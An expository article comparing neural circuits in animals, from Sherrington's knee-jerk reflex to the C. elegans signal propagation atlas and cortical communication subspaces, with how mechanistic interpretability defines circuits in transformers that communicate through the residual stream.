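# Neural circuits and transformer circuits: synaptic wiring compared with communication through the residual stream

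## What "circuit" means for neurons and for transformers

A neural circuit is a group of neurons and the specific synapses between them that neuroscientists think explain some behaviour. The idea grew out of work on spinal reflexes from the 1890s onward, especially by the English physiologist Charles Sherrington. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have used the word for parts of those networks since 2020, and for parts of transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2021. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, they study a trained network's internal activity and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to work out how it computes its output. The parts of a transformer are not connected by wires of the kind the word "circuit" suggests, so much of the comparison concerns what connects them instead.

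A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, fires an electrical impulse along a fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the impulse usually releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. The chemical makes the next neuron more likely to fire at an excitatory synapse and less likely to fire at an inhibitory one. A connectome is a map of all the synaptic connections researchers could find in a nervous system or part of one. A synaptic circuit is a set of neurons and synapses selected from the connectome because they seem to account for something the animal does.

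A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position, and passes it through a stack of layers containing attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head takes information from the vectors at some positions and adds a transformed version of it to the vector at another. An MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time and adds its result at that same position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. The residual stream is the running sum at each position, made up of the token's original vector plus everything the components have added so far. Each component takes its input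 from the stream and adds its output back to it, so components affect one another only through the stream.

### The knee jerk

The simplest synaptic circuit that does anything recognisable is the one a doctor tests with a small hammer. The hammer hits the tendon at the knee, which stretches the quadriceps, the muscle at the front of the thigh that straightens the leg. Sensors inside the muscle, called spindles, respond to the stretch and set off impulses in a sensory neuron whose fibre runs into the back of the spinal cord. According to University of Oregon's *Spinal Reflexes*, a textbook chapter, the fibre there acts along two routes:

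- The sensory neuron excites the motor neuron of the quadriceps. The quadriceps contracts and the lower leg kicks.
- The sensory neuron also excites an interneuron, a cell that lies between other neurons inside the cord. The interneuron inhibits the motor neuron of the hamstring, the muscle at the back of the thigh that bends the knee. The hamstring relaxes and the quadriceps has less to pull against.

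Physiologists call the second effect reciprocal inhibition, and neither effect requires the brain. The sensory neuron excites both of the cells it contacts, and one muscle tightens while the other relaxes only because one of the routes includes an inhibitory interneuron. The connections explain the movement in this sense. Without the direct synapse, the diagram would predict no kick, and without the interneuron, it would predict a kick against a hamstring that has not relaxed.

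The circuit in the modern diagram began as a hypothesis about cells, which Sherrington inferred from the behaviour of muscles. *Pioneers in CNS inhibition*, by Callister, Schaefer and colleagues, recounts that when he began, most physiologists thought the knee jerk was too fast to pass through the spinal cord. His first note on the subject, in 1893, showed from experiments on dogs and monkeys that it was a true reflex. He stimulated sensory nerves and watched which muscles moved. He published his first sketch of how reciprocal innervation might work in 1905, but nobody recorded from inside a spinal motor neuron until 1951.

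In his Nobel lecture, *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, Sherrington (1932) argued that there is no special kind of inhibitory impulse. A sensory nerve causes inhibition "directly or indirectly" at some places in the spinal cord, and the same nerve, probably even the same fibre, can excite at others. The interneuron in the modern diagram is the indirect route. However, Sherrington had no satisfactory evidence that a fibre which inhibits a given unit ever excites that same unit.

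He also measured how excitation and inhibition combine. He evoked a reflex twitch of constant size and used the drop in muscle tension to estimate how many motor units an inhibitory volley had silenced. Two inhibitory volleys reduced the twitch more than one did, and an excitatory volley delivered between them cancelled part of the inhibition. He concluded that excitation and inhibition sum algebraically at the individual neuron. If each connection in a wiring diagram is given a sign and a strength, the diagram can therefore be used to calculate the total input to each cell.

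### The Sherringtonian view and its rival

David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) name a general view of how to explain cognition after Sherrington. On this Sherringtonian view, explanations of thought will resemble explanations of reflexes. They will specify particular neurons, the point-to-point connections between them, and each neuron's transfer function, the rule by which it turns its inputs into an output. Such explanations can include biophysical details such as cell types and neurotransmitters at the level of implementation, or only nodes, weighted connections and transfer functions at the level of the algorithm. The algorithmic version matters more for a comparison with transformers because it doesn't require the nodes to be cells.

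Their example is a task in which monkeys judge which way a field of dots is drifting. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in visual area MT respond to motion in their preferred direction and pass signals to neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which add up the evidence until the total reaches a threshold and the monkey moves its eyes. Later findings have challenged this account of the lateral intraparietal area, but it still illustrates how a Sherringtonian explanation works, as a chain of steps that are each carried out by identifiable cells.

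Barack and Krakauer contrast this with the Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who showed how distributed networks can compute. On this view, the activity of a whole population of neurons explains behaviour. That activity is treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and computation is movement through that space or a transformation from one space to another. In the dots task, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area show no build-up of evidence individually, but their combined activity does. Single cells and their wiring still matter on the Hopfieldian view, but indirectly, because they explain why the population has the space it has.

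Barack and Krakauer think the Sherringtonian approach may be adequate for simple sensorimotor behaviour but fails for cognition. They grant that a Sherringtonian can accept a population code, as long as each neuron plays a definite part in it because of its properties and connections. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an explanation should start from the connections or from the space of population activity. Each view fits part of a transformer, since its components look like nodes and the residual stream through which they communicate is a vector space.

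### How the word moved into machine learning

Early work on the internals of neural networks mostly examined what single units respond to. Barez and colleagues mention work from 2014 that found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier, and later studies of recurrent networks that found units tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. These findings left researchers in roughly the position of a physiologist who has catalogued cells but has no diagram of how they connect.

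In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying the connections within InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, using an approach they openly borrowed from neuroscience and cell biology. They held that the network's basic units are features, which are directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons, that respond to something one can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. The paper's glossary gives a stricter definition, in which edges connect features in adjacent layers and carry the weights between them. A positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

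Olah and colleagues' best-worked example is a unit that detects curves of a certain orientation. An earlier, cruder curve detector feeds into it through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, so the later unit responds most when short curved segments line up along a longer one. When they have opposite orientations, the weights are inhibitory. Olah and colleagues could set such weights by hand and get a unit that largely mimicked the real one, which is a stronger test of this explanation than visual inspection.

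A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. It has one pathway for left-facing heads and another for right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. This mutual inhibition closely resembles reciprocal inhibition in the spinal cord.

When the term "circuit" first moved into machine learning, it kept most of Sherrington's scheme. The nodes became features, which a neuron may or may not match, and the wires became weights, which anyone with the model file can read. But the fit was imperfect from the start. Some of the published weights are two successive sets of weights multiplied together, leaving out the nonlinear step between them. More direct routes bypass the dog-head circuit, and the curve detectors have a long tail of small connections. Worse, some neurons respond to several unrelated things (one fires for cat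 faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars). If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) states that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. The paper studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and three parts of the older definition did not hold even for these.

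In a transformer circuit, connected layers need not be adjacent. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless something later cancels it, so a layer can affect any layer above it. Elhage and colleagues describe these implicit connections with "virtual weights", which are calculated by multiplying the matrix through which one layer writes to the stream by the matrix through which a later layer reads from it. Individual coordinates of the stream are not natural units in the way neurons are, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues use attention heads as their units instead. The connections between token positions are also not fixed, because each head computes which positions to take information from for each text.

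"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses "circuit" for objects of two sizes. The smaller kind lies within a single attention head and is a product of weight matrices. The query-key circuit determines where the head takes information from, and the output-value circuit determines what effect that information has. The larger kind involves several heads, and the paper's main example is the mechanism around induction heads. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. At B's position, a head in the first layer has added a record to the residual stream that the previous token was A. At the second A, a head in the second layer matches the current token against such records, finds B's position, and raises the probability that B comes next. The two heads are connected only through what the first one wrote to the stream. The mechanism works even on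 repeated sequences of random tokens that the model has never seen, where ordinary statistics of language don't help.

The meaning of "circuit" changed again with larger models, which were too complex to explain all at once. Researchers began to pick a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, and look for the parts responsible. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe circuit analysis as the search for small subnetworks that explain a behaviour on a dataset, whereas the 2020 definition did not involve a dataset.

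The most studied case concerns sentences that mention two people, say Matthew and Robert, and then continue "Robert gave a ring to". The model should predict "Matthew". Wang and colleagues first worked out the circuit in the small version of GPT-2, and Merullo and colleagues reproduced it in the medium-sized version. Some heads detect that "Robert" has occurred twice. Others, called inhibition heads, then write a signal about the repeated name into the residual stream. That signal causes a last group, the mover heads, to avoid "Robert" and attend to "Matthew", which they copy into the prediction.

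The circuit looks much like a reflex diagram, including the inhibition. But an inhibitory synapse makes the next cell less active, whereas an inhibition head adds a vector that changes where the mover heads copy from and leaves them copying as before. A head's effect on the correct answer can also change sign between tasks. Merullo and colleagues found that on a second task, about the colours of objects, the inhibition heads were active and worked mildly against the correct answer. An edge in the diagram therefore can't be labelled "excitatory" or "inhibitory", because it carries a whole vector whose effect depends on what the receiving component does with it.

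### The current definition

Researchers studying language models have since converged on defining a circuit by its edges. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to transformers that process images. It represents the model as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$ whose nodes $V$ are the model's components. An edge $(u, v)$ in $E$ represents the contribution that $u$ makes to the input of $v$ through the residual stream. A circuit is any subset of the edges, $E_C \subseteq E$.

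By that definition alone a random handful of edges would do. What makes a circuit worth reporting is faithfulness. If $M_T$ measures how well the model performs a task $T$, the circuit is faithful when

$$M_T(E) - M_T(E_C) \le \epsilon,$$

that is, when confining the computation to the chosen edges costs no more than some small amount of performance. This is a long way from the curve detectors. There one looked at weights and asked what algorithm they spelled out. Here one can find a circuit, and show that it passes the test, without yet knowing what any edge in it is for.

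Another current definition, from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), is operational. It treats a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and the subgraph depends on the method used to find it. The definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require the circuit to be as small as possible, because finding the smallest one is computationally intractable. Under this definition, every model has a circuit for every task, if only a trivial one. Barez and colleagues also distinguish circuits for a capability, which must hold over a whole dataset, from circuits that trace how the model answered one query. The second kind usually has features as nodes, which makes it closer to the 2020 definition.

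### What the comparison has to settle

In the spinal cord, the natural node is the neuron, which has a membrane around it, although the single sensory neuron in the knee-jerk diagram stands for a population. In a transformer, the analyst chooses the nodes, and the choice affects the findings. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once using whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as nodes, with 234 to 1,188 per model, and once using individual MLP neurons, with more than 229,000. For each example, they kept the top-scoring tenth of the nodes. With one of their two scoring methods, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, compared with 3.9% for neurons. However, knocking out a task's own component-level circuit reduced performance on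 that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out other tasks' circuits, while the neuron-level circuits were specific to their tasks.

The edges of a neural circuit are synapses, which are physical structures at particular places, and most pairs of neurons in a brain have none between them. In a transformer, as Li and Subramani point out, the output of any component can influence any component downstream, because every component adds its output to the same residual stream. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of possible edges grows as $L^2H^2$. A list of which components can affect which is therefore the same for every transformer of a given design, trained or untrained. A connectome is more informative than such a list, though it also leaves much of a circuit's function undetermined.

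A missing edge may also not mean the same thing in the two fields. The knee-jerk diagram has no line from the sensory neuron straight to the hamstring's motor neuron because there is no such synapse. In a transformer, a connection left out of the circuit usually still exists and carries a signal. Żukowska and colleagues drop an edge if the output hardly changes when they replace what it carries with what it would have carried on an altered input, such as a photograph of a zebra with the zebra painted out. The missing edge therefore means only that the connection mattered little by that test and on those inputs. Sometimes no one has judged the individual edges at all. Makou and colleagues note that most studies evaluate a circuit with every outgoing edge of each selected component left in place. In their own experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over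 keeping only the selected edges.

Finally, researchers have to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. Merullo and colleagues found that the name task and the colour task shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%, so it is unclear whether these are two circuits or one circuit with two uses. Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, having the model continue a repeated sequence, and varied only how rare the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models and found that the circuits' structure varied with token frequency, but that these differences did not reliably affect function. Edges found in only one frequency band also worked in the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect a difference in small models that used two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues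 conclude that this kind of search finds one subgraph from a set of equally good ones.

Even in the spinal cord, it can be hard to decide which fibres belong to a circuit. Sherrington's lecture describes a reflex in which bending one knee makes the extensor muscle of the other leg contract smoothly, without overshoot. When he cut the contracting muscle's sensory nerve, the muscle still contracted, but abruptly and with overshoot. The reflex can happen without these sensory fibres, but they had restrained the contraction. Whether they belong to the circuit depends on whether we want to explain only the contraction or also its smoothness.

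## What a wiring diagram tells us about a neural circuit

Sherrington had to infer the connections inside the spinal cord from what muscles did, but anatomists can now look at such connections directly. They cut nervous tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and follow every fibre from one slice to the next to reconstruct each cell's shape. At a chemical synapse, the images show which cell sends signals and which receives them, because the sending side contains small sacs of transmitter. Gap junctions, which are pores that let current flow straight from one cell into another, are harder to see.

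The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A 2020 map of the central part of a fruit fly's brain covered about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. A 2024 map of a whole adult fly brain covered about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

### What follows from a synapse, or from its absence

A synapse from neuron A to neuron B shows that A could affect B, but not how strongly, with which sign or under what conditions. A missing synapse supports the firmer conclusion that A does not affect B directly, at least not by synaptic transmission. Much of the information in a connectome lies in these missing synapses. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) count only 3,250 one-way connections among 188 neurons in the worm's head,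 even though they accept a single contact in any of four mapped worms as a connection. That is about 9% of the possible connections, so the map rules out a direct synaptic effect for the other 91%.

The word "directly" matters a great deal here. Take a network simple enough to treat as linear, and let $W_{ij}$ be the strength of the direct connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. If an experimenter drives the neurons with an input $u$ and their activity settles at $x$, then

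$$x = Wx + u, \quad \text{so} \quad x = (I - W)^{-1}u = u + Wu + W^2u + W^3u + \dots$$

provided the connections are weak enough for the series to converge. The term $Wu$ contains the effects that cross one synapse, $W^2u$ those that cross two, and so on. A connectome fixes which entries of $W$ are zero. An effective connection, meaning the measured influence of one neuron on another over all routes between them, corresponds to an entry of the whole sum. It can be large where there is no synapse at all, and it can be close to zero where there is a strong one, if an indirect route cancels the direct one. Real neurons aren't linear, but the distinction between direct and total influence applies to them too.

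*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that no neuron in the worm is more than four synaptic hops from any other. Because signals can travel by these indirect routes, the lack of a direct synapse between two neurons almost never shows that one has no influence on the other.

Anatomy also doesn't reliably supply the nonzero entries of $W$. In the published version of the same study, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, so even the sign of a connection can be ambiguous. In the worm, a neuron called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides.

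Synapse counts are also a poor guide to importance. A worm accelerates forwards when touched lightly on the tail. In the 1980s, researchers used the wiring diagram to choose neurons that might control this response, killed them with a laser and watched which worms stopped responding. The sensory neurons in the tail, called PLM, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes, the interneuron PVC, was essential, and PLM contacts it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touches to the head, the essential connection consisted of two synapses out of 58. The diagram was a good source of hypotheses, but selecting the connections with the most synapses would have missed the essential ones.

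### A compass in the fly's brain

Sometimes, though, the pattern of connections explains much of a computation. The fly's sense of direction is perhaps the clearest case. Compass neurons send branches into a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain, and each neuron covers one wedge of the ring. At any moment the neurons in one part of the ring are active, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, even in the dark. Something must therefore move the bump in the right direction by roughly the right amount.

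The wiring contains a mechanism that could move the bump when the fly turns. The compass neurons excite two sets of shifting neurons, which project back to the ring slightly to one side of where their input came from, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. During a turn, one set receives extra input, so it excites the compass neurons on its side of the bump more strongly than the other set excites those on the opposite side, and the bump shifts. Broad inhibition keeps a second bump from forming. Theorists proposed a ring with offset connections for the rat's head-direction system in the 1990s, and researchers can trace the offset synapse by synapse in the fly connectome.

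On the Sherringtonian view, a circuit should be explained this way. From a diagram without the offset, we would predict a bump that stays put, just as we would predict no kick from a knee-jerk diagram without its direct synapse. But researchers had recorded the moving bump before the connectome was available, so they knew what computation to look for. Another part of the compass is much harder to read from the diagram. Visual neurons make many connections onto the ring that let landmarks correct the bump's position, but Randi and colleagues point out that plasticity selects which of these connections operate. The diagram therefore shows what the fly could learn, and a different fly, or the same fly in another room, may use a different subset of the connections.

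### Several circuits in one diagram

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion is a more extreme example. This cluster of about 27 neurons generates the rhythms that move the stomach. The pyloric rhythm, which has three phases, runs all the time, while the gastric mill rhythm starts and stops. Physiologists conventionally assign some neurons to each rhythm, but the two groups have many synapses between them, and many of the neurons switch between rhythms.

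Physiologists worked out this diagram with electrodes, so they know whether each chemical synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, which electron microscopy would have left open. The chemical synapses are all inhibitory, and there are also many electrical synapses. Even so, it is hard to predict what the network will do. Some pairs of neurons inhibit each other but are also electrically coupled, and the coupling tends to make them active together. Other pairs are connected by parallel routes. For example, the neuron PD inhibits IC through a chemical synapse and can also affect it through a third neuron, LP, which has an electrical synapse with IC.

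Which of the possible outcomes occurs depends largely on neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine, serotonin and many peptides that change how neurons and synapses behave over seconds to hours. In the crab's ganglion, they act on every neuron and synapse. A modulator can silence a synapse that is visible in the anatomy, strengthen one that previously had no effect, or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Randi and colleagues describe such modulation as selecting connections from "a menu of possible latent circuits". Identifying the circuit in operation therefore requires knowing the chemical state as well as the cells.

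Recording the switch doesn't necessarily show how it happened, either. In a simulation of five cells, one pair of neurons oscillates fast, another pair oscillates slowly, and a hub neuron between them can join either rhythm. Weakening the electrical synapses, the chemical synapses onto the hub, or the mutual inhibition within each pair moves the hub from the slow rhythm to the fast one. All three changes leave the wiring diagram the same and produce roughly the same behaviour.

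Something similar happens in a single sensory neuron in the worm, ADL, which responds to a pheromone. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone. Its gap junctions, which lead to a hub neuron called RMG, promote the opposite behaviour, gathering with other worms. A peptide receptor on RMG can quiet the gap-junction route while leaving the chemical synapses working. ADL's connections alone are therefore not enough to tell whether this is an avoidance circuit or an attraction circuit.

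### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

All of these cases concern a few cells that researchers had a reason to study. Randi and colleagues measured effective connections across the worm's whole head. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried a light-sensitive protein that activates the cell and an indicator that brightens when calcium rises, a sign of activity. They identified the neurons by name using coloured markers. They kept the worm awake but held it still, and aimed a laser spot about the size of one neuron at a single cell for up to half a second. They recorded how the other neurons responded and moved to a new target every 30 seconds.

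Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They recorded each pair between 1 and 59 times. They counted a pair as functionally connected if the second neuron's responses differed reliably from its activity in recordings without stimulation, with a false discovery rate of 5%. About 6% of the pairs, 1,310 in all, met this criterion. These are effective connections in the sense above, since a signal may have taken any route from the first neuron to the second.

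The results broadly agree with the anatomy. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to pass the test than pairs without one, and the chance of passing fell as the shortest anatomical route grew longer. Some individual responses also matched predictions. For instance, stimulating the neuron SAADL inhibited OLLR, as expected from SAADL's transmitter and OLLR's receptors. But the shortest anatomical route between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 hops, so either signals often pass through intermediate neurons or some of them don't travel by synapses.

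Some of the other 94% of pairs may still be functionally connected. A pair can fail the test for a connection because its responses were weak, because they varied from trial to trial, or because there were too few trials. Randi and colleagues therefore used a separate test for the absence of a connection. They counted a pair as functionally non-connected only if its responses were demonstrably close to the unstimulated background, within a margin of 1.2 standard deviations. Most pairs passed neither test, so the atlas doesn't show whether they are connected.

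Even the second test cannot show that two neurons never communicate. Its result depends on a margin that the researchers chose. The measurements also come from stimulating one neuron at a time in immobilised worms, from a strain that crawls at a fifth of the normal speed or less when free to move. A synapse that needs two inputs at once, or that works only when the worm is hungry, would look inactive. An inhibitory synapse onto an already quiet neuron would have no visible effect, so the 11% of functional connections found to be inhibitory is probably an underestimate. Many pairs with a direct synapse passed the test for non-connection because those synapses had little effect under these conditions, which does not necessarily mean that the anatomists drew them by mistake.

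The atlas is also hard to compare with the connectome because it measures the total influence of one neuron on another, while the connectome shows only direct contacts. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the worm's network, taking synaptic strengths from the connectome, estimating signs from gene expression, and using standard assumptions about how fast neurons and synapses react. They activated each simulated neuron and let the signal spread over every route. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses.

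However, the model failed to predict how large each response would be. Its $R^2$, a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0, which means that it did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. A negative value was possible because the fitted line had to pass through the origin. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without allowing any connection that the anatomy lacked. Agreement improved but remained poor. This second result is more interesting because wrong guesses about strength and sign can no longer explain the whole mismatch. The fit still relied on simplifying assumptions, including a linear network at steady state, which could account for some of the failure.

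### The signals that bypass synapses

Another possible cause was signalling outside the wiring. Besides ordinary synaptic vesicles, neurons have dense-core vesicles, which hold neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids) and monoamines such as dopamine. Neurons often release these molecules away from synapses. The molecules then diffuse through the fluid between cells and can act on any cell they reach that has a suitable receptor.

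The gene *unc-31* encodes a protein that helps dense-core vesicles release their contents, and worms without it should keep their ordinary synaptic transmission. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 such mutants. Many functional connections remained, as expected if synapses carry most signals, but a smaller proportion of neuron pairs passed the test than in normal worms. The mutants' responses also matched the anatomical model somewhat better, though still not well.

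The neuron RID is the most persuasive single example. It has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the model predicted that URX, ADL and AWB neurons would not respond to it. In normal worms they responded strongly, and in the mutants the responses shrank or vanished. The shortest synaptic routes from RID to the neurons recorded take two or three hops and depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types of neuron have receptors for peptides that RID makes, so peptide signaling seems the best explanation for their responses.

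To find more such cases, Randi and colleagues searched for pairs that passed the test for a connection in normal worms and the test for non-connection in the mutants. They found 53. This is probably an undercount, because a pair that communicates by both synapse and peptide would not qualify. But Randi and colleagues also give three reasons for caution about the 53. A signal could cross a synapse for part of its journey and still depend on peptides, neurons may release dense-core vesicles at synapses too, and the mutation may have effects nobody has noticed. The peptide signals were about as fast as functional connections in general, so they cannot all be the slow adjustments to a synaptic network that neuroscientists have often pictured.

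### Modules, hubs and a second look at the wiring

Connectomes and signals could differ for individual pairs of neurons but still match in larger groups. Neuroscientists often divide a connectome into modules, which are sets of neurons with similar patterns of connection, and assume that these correspond to functional units. Dvali and colleagues tested this by applying the same module-finding method to the worm's connectome and to the atlas. The connectome divided into 20 modules and the atlas into six. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the two divisions scored 0.105. Forcing them to have the same number of modules did not improve the match.

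The one clear match was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Of the 20 neurons in its anatomical module, 15 fell into a single signalling module of 17 neurons. The pharynx has only two synaptic connections with the rest of the network, so perhaps a module has to be almost isolated anatomically to show up in the signals. Even the pharynx was less isolated in the atlas than in the wiring.

Hub neurons didn't match much better. Only AVEL and AVER, a left–right pair that helps drive backward movement, were among the most highly connected neurons in both the connectome and the atlas. This comparison is less reliable than the previous one because the number of functional connections a neuron had was strongly correlated ($r = 0.71$) with how often the experimenters had observed it. Dvali and colleagues argue, however, that sampling cannot explain the hubs entirely. Other evidence does support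 a role for anatomical hubs. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites work in which inhibiting several of them selectively disrupted the correlations in activity across the worm's brain.

A later model from the same laboratory is good evidence that the wiring still matters. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a noisy linear dynamical system with a sparse matrix of synaptic weights. The researchers constrained the model with the connectome and fitted it to recordings from the stimulation experiments. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, they trained it on part of the data and had it infer the rest. It captured responses between neurons whether or not they shared a direct synapse. It performed poorly when they scrambled the connections or let it use any connection it liked. Andrew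 Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

This result is compatible with the 2023 one because the earlier simulation took its connection strengths from synapse counts, while the later model learned them from activity. The connectome seems to be a good guide to which entries of $W$ in the equation above are zero, but a bad guide to the size of the others. It is still unclear how strongly the model's success is evidence against peptide signaling. Every neuron in the network is within four hops of every other, so a flexible model could reproduce a peptide signal by routing it through a chain of synapses that the worm doesn't use. The failure of the scrambled wiring shows that the real connections contain useful information, but not that every route the model found is real. The Transmitter reports a similar reservation from Hannes Buelow,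 a neuroscientist outside the team, who would like to see the model tested on a well-understood part of the connectome.

### Peptides as a shared medium

At first sight, extrasynaptic signals resemble a transformer's residual stream more than anything else in neuroscience does. A neuron releases a peptide into a shared fluid rather than to a particular cell, and which cells respond depends on which have the receptor. If another cell starts making the receptor, it can respond too, without any change in the neuron that releases the peptide.

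No synapse marks a monoamine or peptide connection, so researchers have to map these connections from molecular data. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene expression to work out which worm neurons could signal to which by monoamine. The network they found is star-like, with a few interconnected hubs that broadcast to many cells. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* does the same for peptides, combining gene expression and anatomy with biochemical tests of which peptide activates which receptor. This draft map is dense and decentralised, and several of its hubs are neurons that few people had studied. The Transmitter reports that a worm neuron has, on average, more peptide connections than synaptic ones.

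Peptide maps, like synaptic connectomes, show possible connections. If one neuron makes a peptide and another has the receptor for it, the machinery for a signal exists, but researchers still have to stimulate the first neuron to find out whether a signal passes. Like a transformer's list of possible edges, the peptide map includes so many connections that it rules out less than a synaptic connectome does.

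The peptides share the fluid but remain separate signals, because each is a distinct molecule and most do not activate a given receptor. In a transformer, each component instead adds a vector to a single sum, and later components have to extract their input from the total. Peptides come close to being summed this way only where they compete for a receptor. In the worm, the neuron RID and the pharyngeal neuron M3L make different peptides that activate the same receptor, NPR-4. A cell with no other relevant receptor could not distinguish the two senders.

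A neuron cannot release a negative amount of a peptide to cancel what another neuron has released, whereas one transformer component can subtract what another has written to the residual stream. Peptides also thin out with distance and disappear with time, but what a transformer component writes does not fade in this way. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's small size may suit it unusually well to fast peptide signalling, and that in a mammal's much larger brain such signals may be slower, weaker or more local.

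### Subspaces between cortical areas

In the mammalian cortex, the likeness to a shared channel comes instead from how one population of neurons responds to another. The first visual area, V1, sends a great many axons to the second, V2, but João Semedo and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, found that V2 responds to only a few kinds of change in V1's activity.

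They recorded from dozens of neurons in both areas at once in anaesthetised monkeys that were viewing moving gratings. Responses to the same grating vary from one presentation to the next, and Semedo and colleagues asked how well they could predict the variation in V2 from the variation in V1. If $X$ holds the activity of the V1 neurons, with one row per moment and one column per neuron, and $Y$ holds that of the V2 neurons, the prediction is

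$$\hat{Y} = XB, \qquad B = UV^{\top}.$$

The matrix $U$ has $m$ columns, each a pattern of activity across V1. The matrix $V$ determines how strongly each V2 neuron responds to each pattern. When $m$ is small, only a few patterns can affect the prediction for V2, and a change in V1 activity orthogonal to all of them does not change that prediction. Semedo and colleagues found that a small $m$ predicted V2 as well as an unrestricted $B$ did. Predicting a separate group of V1 neurons from the same data required more dimensions, so the restriction reflects the communication between the areas and not simply V1's own activity. The patterns that mattered for V2 were also not the ones in which V1 varied most.

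Neurons can be very active without affecting the cell that receives their signals. Suppose that cell adds up the firing of two neurons. If one speeds up by ten impulses a second while the other slows down by ten, the sum does not change. Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical Activity in the Null Space*, proposed that monkeys use such cancellation when they prepare to reach. Neurons in the motor cortex become very active before the movement, but mostly in combinations whose effects on the muscles cancel, so the arm stays still. The same neurons can therefore prepare a movement without starting it and later help produce it.

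One set of neurons can also communicate through more than one channel. In a later study of V1, V2 and another visual area, V4, Semedo and colleagues (2022) found that signals ran mainly forwards, from V1 to the later areas, just after a stimulus appeared, and mainly backwards during spontaneous activity. The activity patterns most strongly correlated between the areas differed between the two periods. The researchers suggest that forward and backward signals use separate channels, so feedback need not disturb the signals V1 sends forward.

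An ordinary wiring diagram would not reveal these subspaces, because it lists synapses but not their weights. When every V1 neuron contacts every V2 neuron, the weight matrix can have rank one, so that only one pattern of V1 activity gets through, or full rank, so that no pattern is lost. The list of synapses is the same in both cases. A transformer component may likewise read only a few directions of a much larger vector.

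But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the worm. Semedo and colleagues measured correlations, and two areas can vary together because a third drives both. They did not stimulate a chosen pattern in V1 to see whether V2's activity changed in response. The estimated subspace also depends on which neurons the electrodes recorded, whereas a transformer's weights are available in full.

V1 and V2 each have their own neurons, and the axons between them convert the activity of one population into input for the other. V2 also sends signals back to V1, where neurons combine them with their other inputs and respond to the combination. The two areas do not share a vector to which both add and from which a third area could read the sum. A third area that needs information from both has to receive axons from both, or from another area that has already combined it.

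## How transformer components communicate through the residual stream

Every token position in a transformer has the kind of shared vector that V1 and V2 lack. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches a given layer at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i).$$

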